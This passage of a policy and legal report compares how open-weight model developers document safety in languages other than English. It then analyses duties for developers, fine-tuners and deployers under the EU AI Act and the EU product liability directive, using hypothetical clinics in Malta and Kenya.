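The same thing happens even with the guard model that OpenAI later made from gpt-oss. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* again uses MMMLU to test languages and finds that the guard does about as well as the original models. This shows that it can still answer knowledge questions in Swahili, but a deployer screening Swahili messages would need to know how often it recognises a threat or dangerous medical advice.

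OpenAI openly leaves some of the safety work to others. It calls its document a model card rather than a system card because other organisations will build the systems and "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe". It also warns that some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's own products. It suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where privacy and cost matter, but says the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The suggestion about global health would attract users such as a Swahili-speaking clinic.

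### Meta's clause on other languages

Meta has been the most explicit about who is responsible for languages it doesn't support. Its model card for Llama 2, from July 2023, listed use in any language other than English as out of scope. The Llama 3 card, from April 2024, kept that line but added a note allowing developers to fine-tune the model for other languages if they complied with the licence and the acceptable use policy.

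Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 with eight supported languages. Meta now made anyone who fine-tuned the model for another language responsible for ensuring its safe use in that language. The card also strongly discouraged developers from letting the model converse in unsupported languages without fine-tuning and additional controls.

The Llama 4 card, from April 2025, has much the same clause. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, reports that they support 12 languages. These include Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog but not Chinese, Bengali or Swahili. Meta says the pretraining data includes 200 languages, so about 188 of them are unsupported. Meta's FAQ also confirms that developers may fine-tune Llama for languages Meta does not officially support.

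There are good reasons for such a clause. It allows the adaptation that makes open weights valuable to speakers of neglected languages, and it states where Meta's own commitment ends. A fine-tuner who reads it knows that Meta has not vouched for the model in Swahili, whereas a vaguer claim of "multilingual support" would leave that unclear.

But the clause assigns this work to fine-tuners without giving them the information they need to do it. The Llama 4 card has no safety results for the 188 unsupported languages, no indication of which are least safe, and no examples of the refusals Meta trained into the model. Fine-tuners have to measure the model's safety themselves before they train it, or they can't tell whether their training made it better or worse.

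Meta could have provided at least some of this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, for each supported language, how often Meta's largest model gave harmful replies and how often it wrongly refused harmless requests. The paper also states that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and that Meta needed to collect good safety data in each one. Meta therefore knew in 2024 that English results were a poor guide to safety in other languages, and it could measure the difference.

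### The newest American releases

Developers' latest announcements contain less information for someone who works in Swahili. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) presents an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and long tasks. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights are open, and reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. Meta names no languages in the announcement. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and encourages them to customise the model.

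Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it also aims mainly at programmers and companies. The comparison table in Amazon (2026) has 12 benchmarks for coding, science and professional work, none of which compares languages or tests safety. The download page, Amazon's *Ergo*, has one language tag, "English". Uploaders add such tags to help people search, and a tag alone doesn't show whether Amazon tested other languages, discourages their use, or did not think about them. In one demonstration in the announcement, Ergo sorts a weekend's customer support email, a task that can involve languages other than English.

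### Seven releases compared

The table also includes Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025 with a list of 119 languages and dialects. The table is only a selection, and six of its seven releases come from American companies, so it is weak evidence about Chinese or European practice. For the last two releases, it covers only the announcements and, for Ergo, the tag on the download page.

| Release | Languages claimed | Capability by language | Safety by language | Who should ensure safety in other languages |
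|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, April 2025 | 12 supported, 200 in pretraining | Averages only | None | Whoever adapts it to another language |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | 119 languages and dialects | Yes, for some languages | None | Not addressed |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | No list | Yes, for 14 languages | None, only by type of harm | Organisations that build on it, in any language |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Over 140 | Averages only | None, English prompts only | Organisations that build on it, in any language |
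| Gemma 4, 2026 | Over 35 supported, over 140 in pretraining | One average for text, separate scores for speech | None, test languages not named | Organisations that build on it, in any language |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | None named | None | None | Not addressed |
| Ergo, December 2026 | English tag | None | None | Not addressed |

Two of the seven developers' documents report text scores for individual languages, but none reports a safety score for any individual language other than English. Cost cannot fully explain the difference. OpenAI tested two models on thousands of knowledge questions in 14 languages, at three levels of reasoning effort. Adding a few hundred harmful requests per language would have taken little extra computation, although OpenAI would also have needed reliable judges of the replies.

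A more likely reason is that developers compete on capability scores, which a shared test, MMMLU, makes easy to compare. A bad safety score in Yoruba would embarrass the one developer that published it, while competitors that published none would avoid criticism, even if their models were less safe.

### What the licences add

The licences contain very little about languages. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss both use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004. It provides the work "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. These terms apply to use in Swahili as they do to any other use, and they include no information about specific uses. OpenAI adds a separate usage policy for gpt-oss.

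Google was stricter with Gemma 3, which people could download from Hugging Face only after agreeing to its terms. That step gave Google a chance to warn everyone who downloaded the model there. The move to Apache 2.0 makes Gemma 4 easier to use and share but removes that step. Meta and Amazon have written their own licences for Muse Spark Open and Ergo, and Meta's limits commercial use.

Anyone who passes on a model generally has to include its licence. Apache 2.0, for example, requires a copy of the licence but not the model card. Llama's licence works similarly, and the clause on unsupported languages is in the card. Someone can therefore redistribute the weights with a licence that contains nothing specific about languages, and leave out the card with the warning.

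### An unsupported language in which the model is fluent

Llama 3.1 supports German but not Polish or Latvian. In the RefusEU tests, the 8-billion-parameter version was nearly as safe in Polish as in German, but in Latvian it gave useful answers to about a third of the harmful requests.

Meta's clause treats Polish and Latvian identically, although the safety problem is fairly small in Polish and serious enough in Latvian that a deployer who ignored the clause would run a dangerous service. "Unsupported" describes the developer's intention, and a model may be nearly as safe in an unsupported language as in a supported one. This was true of the model in the government institutes' test whose developer listed only English.

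Fluency makes the clause easier to overlook. A deployer would notice on the first day if a model replied in gibberish, and would choose another, but has no obvious reason to check the list of supported languages when the model answers everyday questions in good Latvian. The deployer also cannot control which language people use. A company may launch a service in German and find that some of its customers write in Latvian.

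For deployers who do read it, though, the clause is a useful reminder to test the model. A few dozen requests would reveal a gap as large as the one between German and Latvian.

### A language advertised but never safety-tested

A developer has no disclaimer to point to when a language is on its own list of supported languages. Google advertised Gemma 3 as supporting over 140 languages but tested its safety only in English. A reader who saw only the language count would naturally assume that the safety results applied to all of them, and Google doesn't disclose the limit until the last sentence of those results.

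A model can be safer in an untested language than in English. Before Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it complied with fewer harmful requests in Portuguese than in English. Alibaba includes Swahili in its list of 119 languages for Qwen3, but one of Shin and Hwang's automated judges rated far more of the 8-billion-parameter version's replies unsafe in Swahili than in English. A charity could not have predicted either result from Google's or Alibaba's list of languages.

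Advertising a language gives people a reason to choose the model. A charity comparing Llama 4 with Qwen3 for use in Swahili would find the language on Alibaba's list but not on Meta's, and might reasonably prefer Qwen3. A developer that writes a long list and tests only English will therefore attract more users in untested languages than one that writes a short, careful list. Developers would have an incentive to promise less if people judged them only by their promises, but they benefit from listing more languages as long as buyers compare the number.

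### A card that the deployer never read

The clinic network in the Swahili example installed the charity's version of the model, so it visited the charity's page. That page may link to the original model card, but the charity doesn't have to copy over the limitations the developer listed. A charity that tested only for accuracy would probably write about accuracy.

Other deployers never visit a download page. Meta lists seven companies that offer Muse Spark Open through an API, and a deployer can use one of them without opening the model card. Details are also lost when companies copy each other's figures. NVIDIA's page gives the multilingual result for gpt-oss-20b as an average of 75.6%. A deployer who saw only that figure would not learn that OpenAI's own card reports a score of about 50% in Yoruba.

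AI Singapore's card for its Qwen-based model has perhaps the plainest warning mentioned so far, that the team had not aligned the model for safety. Even this warning works only if the next organisation in the chain passes it on. Courts may have to decide how far a warning protects a developer if it never reached the deployer. The patient, who chose the language by writing in it, had no card to consult and never saw the warning.

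## Provider, modifier and deployer: duties under the EU AI Act

Most of what developers write about languages in model cards is voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes some documentation compulsory, and the European Commission can fine developers that fail to provide it. The Act also has rules for organisations that modify a model or build a service with it. None of these rules sets a safety standard for a particular language, but several could indirectly require testing in specific languages.

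The Act treats models and AI systems separately. The weights of Llama or Gemma are a model, while a clinic's text-message service, with its server, instructions and filters, is a system. A model's provider is the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, and the company that runs the repository is not. The organisation that builds a system with the model is the system's provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer. A clinic network that builds and uses its own service is both. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission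 bases its enforcement on them.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since this definition is hard to apply, the European Commission uses training compute as a guide. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions both above and below this threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

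For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model processes in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to four models, using their developers' rounded figures.

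| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | Below the GPAI line |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | GPAI model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | GPAI model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | GPAI model, presumed to have systemic risk |

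The small Qwen model has fewer parameters than the small Llama but is above the threshold because Alibaba trained it on four times as much text. The models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that a charity would probably choose are usually well above the threshold too.

The method of estimating training compute can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. One of the European Commission's examples is an unnamed 1-billion-parameter model trained with 370,000 hours of H100 chip time, the same figure as on Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission multiplies those hours by the chips' top speed and assumes that training used half of that speed, which gives 6.5 × 10²³, about 12 times the figure in the table. Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, but for this model at least one of the two estimates must be far outside that margin.

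### What the developer must document

In its current text (European Commission, *Article 53*), the Act gives providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build systems with the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have extra ones.

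| Duty | Article | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
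| Risk evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 55 | No | No | Yes |

Neither Article 53 nor artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* mentions languages. The annex lists the information developers must give companies that build on their models, such as a model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, and training data. A developer has to disclose that a model accepts text, but not which languages the text can be in.

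The best argument for a duty to disclose language gaps is that Article 53 requires developers to give system providers information that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that knows its model answers a third of harmful requests in Latvian could hardly meet this requirement without disclosing that fact. But for models without systemic risk, Article 53 requires developers to document their tests without requiring any particular safety test, so a developer could test only in English and have nothing awkward to disclose.

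Developers have to address languages directly only in the training summary, where the Commission's template includes a field for the linguistic characteristics of the training data. A charity could learn from this field whether a model was trained on any Maltese text, but not whether it refuses harmful requests in Maltese.

### The open-source exemption

Many open-weight developers do not owe companies the information in Annex XII, because Article 53(2) exempts models with a free and open-source licence, except those with systemic risk. The European Commission interprets the conditions strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The developer may not charge for any of these and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

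Apache 2.0, the licence of Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, appears to meet the licence conditions. Llama's licence does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission lists such thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. A Llama model can therefore come with heavier documentation duties than a Gemma model of the same size, although anyone can download either one.

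The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the ground that open models are already transparent. This is a good reason not to require a separate description of the architecture, which people can examine for themselves. But it doesn't justify exempting developers from disclosing their safety tests, because the weights do not show which languages they tested. The European Commission makes a similar argument about copyright, noting that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Legislators could have kept a duty to disclose safety tests for the same reason, but they did not.

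One condition of the exemption may partly fill this gap, because it requires developers to publish information on how to use the model that covers at least its "capabilities, and limitations". A developer that advertises 140 languages but tests safety in only one arguably has to disclose this as a limitation. Google did so on its model card for Gemma 3 but not on the card for Gemma 4. The Commission doesn't discuss languages in the guidelines, so a developer could reply that untested behaviour is not a known limitation.

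### A licence that excludes a language

A developer that forbids the use of its model in languages it hasn't tested would probably lose the open-source exemption. The European Commission expects an open-source licence to allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on passing the model on under similar conditions. It also allows safety terms that restrict "applications or domains" in which use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but these must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria, and not unfairly target particular groups of users.

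A ban on all use in Maltese fits this exception badly because Maltese is a language, not an application or domain. The ban would cover recipes and homework as well as medical advice, and it would fall almost entirely on Maltese speakers. A narrower term, such as a ban on medical advice in any language in which the deployer has not tested the model, would be more likely to qualify. It restricts a dangerous application, and a deployer can satisfy it by testing. The guidelines do not settle either case.

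A warning in the model card that Maltese is unsupported does not restrict anyone's rights, so it should leave the exemption intact. Developers therefore have a legal reason to warn about a language in the model card rather than forbid its use in the licence. Oddly, a developer that lost the exemption would have to give companies more information about the model, including its limitations, which is what a Maltese deployer needs.

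### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate others. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

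Developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter promise to test a model before release, publish or report various results, and go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The 40-page chapter does not mention human languages.

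Some general terms in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) could cover safety in different languages. Evaluations must match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. The chapter's examples of context are software tools, but a developer that expects use in the 24 official EU languages might reasonably include those languages too. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and a refusal that works in English but fails in Maltese is not very robust. The chapter also lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk.

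These terms would mostly lead to tests for catastrophic misuse. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, including to public health, but a risk is systemic only if it comes from the model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. A signatory might therefore test in Maltese whether its model helps with weapons, but not whether it recommends a dangerous dose to an individual patient. The models that a small clinic can run are also usually trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 14 times its estimated training compute to reach that threshold.

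### Why language fine-tuners rarely become providers

The European Commission calls an organisation that changes another developer's general-purpose AI (GPAI) model a downstream modifier. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

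If a fine-tuner retrains all the weights, both amounts of compute are six times the same number of parameters times the number of tokens. The parameters cancel out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old

The test then compares amounts of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to train it on 5 trillion to become its provider. Training only some of the weights generally takes less compute per token, so a fine-tuner who did that would need even more text.

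No charity has the 5 trillion tokens of Maltese or Swahili text needed to reach the threshold. Zamir and colleagues designed their method for languages with at most 2 billion words of usable text. At a generous three tokens per word, that is 6 billion tokens, and a fine-tuner would have to train on all of them more than 800 times to reach the threshold. If the health charity in the clinic example trained on 10 million tokens of leaflets and nurses' replies, it would reach one 500,000th of the threshold.

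The test is different if the fine-tuner neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it. For an ordinary GPAI model, the threshold is then a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A 27-billion-parameter model reaches this after about 0.2 trillion tokens:

3.3 × 10²² / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ tokens

A government programme covering several languages might gather that much text, but a charity could not. If the developer had trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens and published the figure, the threshold would be about 8.1 × 10²³, or 24 times as high. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore lower the threshold at which someone else becomes a provider.

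Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the Article 55 duties apply as well. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission explains that it wants most developers to be able to adapt models without an excessive burden. The limited duties benefit neglected languages, because a small team would not have the resources to document a whole model that another company had trained.

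But compute is a poor measure of damage to safety training. In Hawkins and colleagues' tests, training on 1,000 harmless Portuguese examples made a small Gemma model much less safe, and that training would fall far below the one-third threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant, perhaps one that added a language. But the criterion is a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a weaker tendency to refuse ordinary harmful requests does not clearly count as any of these.

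The original developer is not responsible for the change either. The European Commission treats later training by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but applies different rules when someone else does the training. If a charity's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in Maltese, the Act's rules on models usually won't require the charity or the developer to find out.

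### Excluding the EU market

A developer can also avoid becoming a provider in the EU. If it releases a model outside the EU and a European company builds the model into a service, the developer is normally the model's provider. The European Commission makes an exception if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The European company then becomes the provider of both the model and the service.

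This would be hard on a small deployer, which would have to summarise training content it had never seen and document tests it had not run. The open-source exemption probably would not apply, since a licence that excludes Europeans does not give everyone free access. A cautious clinic would choose another model, leaving Maltese speakers with fewer options.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 comes close to such an exclusion. Meta does not license these models to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, because the models process images as well as text. But it allows people in the EU to use products that contain the models, so it is doubtful whether Meta has excluded the EU as clearly as the Commission requires.

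### Duties for AI systems

The Act's strongest rules for a clinic apply to AI systems, mainly those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or because the Act lists its use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider gives the system.

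Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it and to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires training and test data to suit the system's purpose, represent the people it is for, and take account of its geographical and behavioural setting. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of these articles mentions users' languages, but a provider could hardly meet them by testing a service for Maltese patients only in English.

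Article 13 comes closest to requiring providers to report results by language. Their instructions for a high-risk system must describe its limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people, which could include speakers of a particular language. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) proposes similar disclosures, but Article 13 makes them a legal duty.

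The Act's language requirements are mostly about documents. Under Article 21, a provider must give the authorities documents in a language they can easily understand, and Article 47 has a similar rule for the declaration that a system complies with the Act. The preamble says deployers should be able to get instructions in a language they understand. A Maltese nurse could therefore receive a system's instructions in Maltese, even though the Act has no express rule on how safely the system answers in Maltese.

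Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The article also requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs to comply. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply GPAI models. Read literally, this entitles a clinic to help from the developer of an open-weight model. It is unclear how this would work when the clinic has downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

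Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. A deployer that read a sample of its Maltese conversations would have a good chance of noticing a failure.

Systems outside the high-risk class have few duties. Under Article 50, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content. Providers and deployers also have to support AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened this last duty from an earlier requirement to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

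The same regulation contains the closest thing in the Act to a duty that covers every language. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put a system on the market if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of a person without their consent. The European Parliament and Council list training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard, and accept that what is reasonable depends partly on whether the release is open-source. The rule concerns what a system can produce, whatever the language of the request, so a safeguard that worked only in English would be hard to defend. It covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it does not apply to a text model that gives dangerous medical advice.

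### Dates and enforcement

The amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council attribute this to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In the table, the dates for models come from the Commission, and those for systems come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
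| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by older systems; the new ban on sexual images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
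| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models in the language studies came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began, and had no such grace period.

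The Commission can now demand information, test models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. A Maltese deployer could use this channel if a developer failed to provide information it owed the deployer about a model's limitations.

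On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, such an order could remove the official download but not the copies already on clinics' servers.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and many have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. The deadline was August 2025.

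### The clinic in Malta

Suppose the clinic network is in Malta. Maltese is an official EU language, but it has only about half a million speakers and little text online. An American developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, tests its safety only in English, and uploads it in 2026 under Apache 2.0. As in the Swahili example, a health charity fine-tunes the model, here on 10 million tokens of Maltese, and the clinics' service gives a patient a dangerous answer about leftover medicines.

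The developer used about 6.3 × 10²³ operations to train its model, so the model counts as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and is not presumed to pose systemic risk. If the developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary and information about the model's capabilities and limitations. It does not have to test the model in Maltese. The Commission could perhaps object that the developer should have listed its English-only testing as a limitation, but that would be a new interpretation of the Act.

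The charity is far below the one-third threshold, so it is not the provider of a GPAI model. If it gives the clinics only the weights, it is not the provider of an AI system either. The Act would then require almost nothing of it, unless the clinics' service is high-risk. In that case, the charity would be a component supplier and would have to help the clinics comply.

The clinic network builds the service and runs it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. Its duties depend on the service's purpose. Software that advises individual patients on their medicines is probably a medical device, and most such software needs an outside assessment. If both are true of this service, it would be high-risk, and the network would have to identify risks, test the service on suitable data and describe its limitations. Testing only in English would not be enough, since every patient writes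 in Maltese. These duties begin in August 2028. If the service is already in use by then, they will apply only if the network later modifies it substantially, although a service intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the meantime, the network has to make sure that patients know they are dealing with a machine, and to support its staff's AI literacy. The safety requirements in EU medical device law already apply.

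The network might instead offer the service only as a guide to general health information. The service could then fall outside the high-risk class, in which case the Act would not require the network to test the answers in Maltese. Patients would probably still ask about their medicines. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in 2026. How those guidelines classify such borderline services will matter more to patients than any of the compute thresholds.

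In the Maltese case, the Act gives most of the work to the clinics. They are well placed to know what language their patients use and what they ask, but least able to find out how the developer trained the model to refuse. The open-source exemption also removes the rule that would have given them documentation automatically.

### The clinic in Kenya

If the clinics are in Kenya and serve only Kenyan patients in Swahili, the Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also cover a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. The clinics meet neither condition, and neither does a charity that adapts the model for them.

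The developer still has duties under the Act, because the same upload makes the model available in Europe. Anyone in Kenya can read the training summary the developer has to publish and any limitations it discloses. Any other protection the Act gives Kenyan patients is incidental. Its definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, so harm only in Kenya would not count. A recall order would apply only to the EU, so the developer could continue to offer the model elsewhere.

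European enforcement could still lead to safer weights. If pressure from the Commission led a developer to improve its model's refusals in Maltese, the developer would probably publish one new version for everyone, and the Kenyan clinics could download it. Whether their patients benefited would depend on how well the new safety training carried over to Swahili, and the Act would not require the developer to test that.

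## Defects, foreseeable use and warnings in liability law

A developer that has no duty under the AI Act to test its model in Maltese may still have to compensate a Maltese patient the model harmed. Regulation sets duties in advance, and authorities enforce them whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability law applies after an injury, when the injured person sues and a court decides who must pay.

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. In a no-fault (strict liability) claim, the person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, however careful the company was. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts judge its safety by its foreseeable use, which includes the intended use and other uses the manufacturer could readily predict, including some misuse. Manufacturers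 also have a duty to warn users of dangers they may not recognise. A substantial modification is a change so significant that the law treats the result as a new product and whoever made the change as its manufacturer.

### Software as a product in the EU

On 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It requires manufacturers to pay compensation, without proof of fault, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim, so a Maltese speaker who got worse answers than an English speaker but suffered none of these harms would not be entitled to compensation under the directive.

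The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or online, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". It doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that a weights file resembles source code because it does nothing until a program runs it. A patient could reply that a component can be any intangible item built into a product, and that the clinic's system cannot answer a question without the weights. The patient's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the new text.

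A defendant might also cite a 2021 judgment under the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. But a newspaper only prints advice that a person wrote, whereas the clinic's software generates a new reply to each patient.

### Defects, disclaimers and proof

Courts applying Article 7 ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect. They consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. A service for Maltese patients that gives dangerous answers in Maltese would probably fail this test. The developer's liability depends more on the facts. If it advertised the model as supporting Maltese, that counts against it. Even if it didn't, a company that invites the whole world to adapt its model can readily predict that people will use it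 in other languages.

A warning that a language is unsupported may lower what people can reasonably expect, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract also cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so the "as is" terms in an open-weight licence would not defeat the patient's claim.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Researchers have reported large safety gaps between languages since 2023, so a developer could hardly use this defence for a gap it had never looked for.

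The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Open weights help the patient because an expert witness can download the original model and test it in Maltese without the developer's cooperation.

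### Free software and commercial activity

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository does not put it on the market unless the uploader acts commercially. Non-profit organisations are usually exempt. The directive does apply to suppliers that charge for the software or ask for personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility.

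A large company that gives its weights away is harder to classify. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, and the preamble's examples include products that a company supplies in a sponsorship campaign. A company that releases a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service arguably does something similar. Some open-weight models may also not count as free and open-source software, because the preamble describes licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. The directive does not settle how that description applies to weights published without their training code or data.

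If the exclusion applies, the patient can still claim from a company that built the free software into its own commercial product. That company, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. A company that deploys a university's free model would therefore pay all the compensation for harm caused by a weakness the university left in it. If the developer supplied the model commercially, the patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could seek a share from the other under national law.

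### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as a manufacturer. Product safety law normally determines which changes are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

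Unlike the AI Act's indicative threshold, this test does not depend on computing power, so training a model on a small amount of harmless text might meet it if that training weakened the model's refusals.

The condition about foresight could favour less careful developers. A court would have more reason to treat the fine-tuner as a new manufacturer if the original developer had never considered languages than if its risk assessment had predicted that fine-tuning for new languages would weaken refusals. Judges may resist an interpretation with this effect.

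A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who fits new tyres to a car can show that they did not touch the brakes, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The charity's best evidence would be a test in which the original model gave the same dangerous answer.

The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, and the directive's definition of control includes authorising a modification. Since open-weight licences generally authorise modification, a literal reading would make developers liable for defects introduced by fine-tuners unknown to them. But under the preamble, merely making it possible for someone to add a component, or failing to forbid it, does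 not count as the manufacturer's consent. A court might well extend that reasoning to modifications and require more than a general licence, such as a joint project with the fine-tuner.

### Application date and national laws

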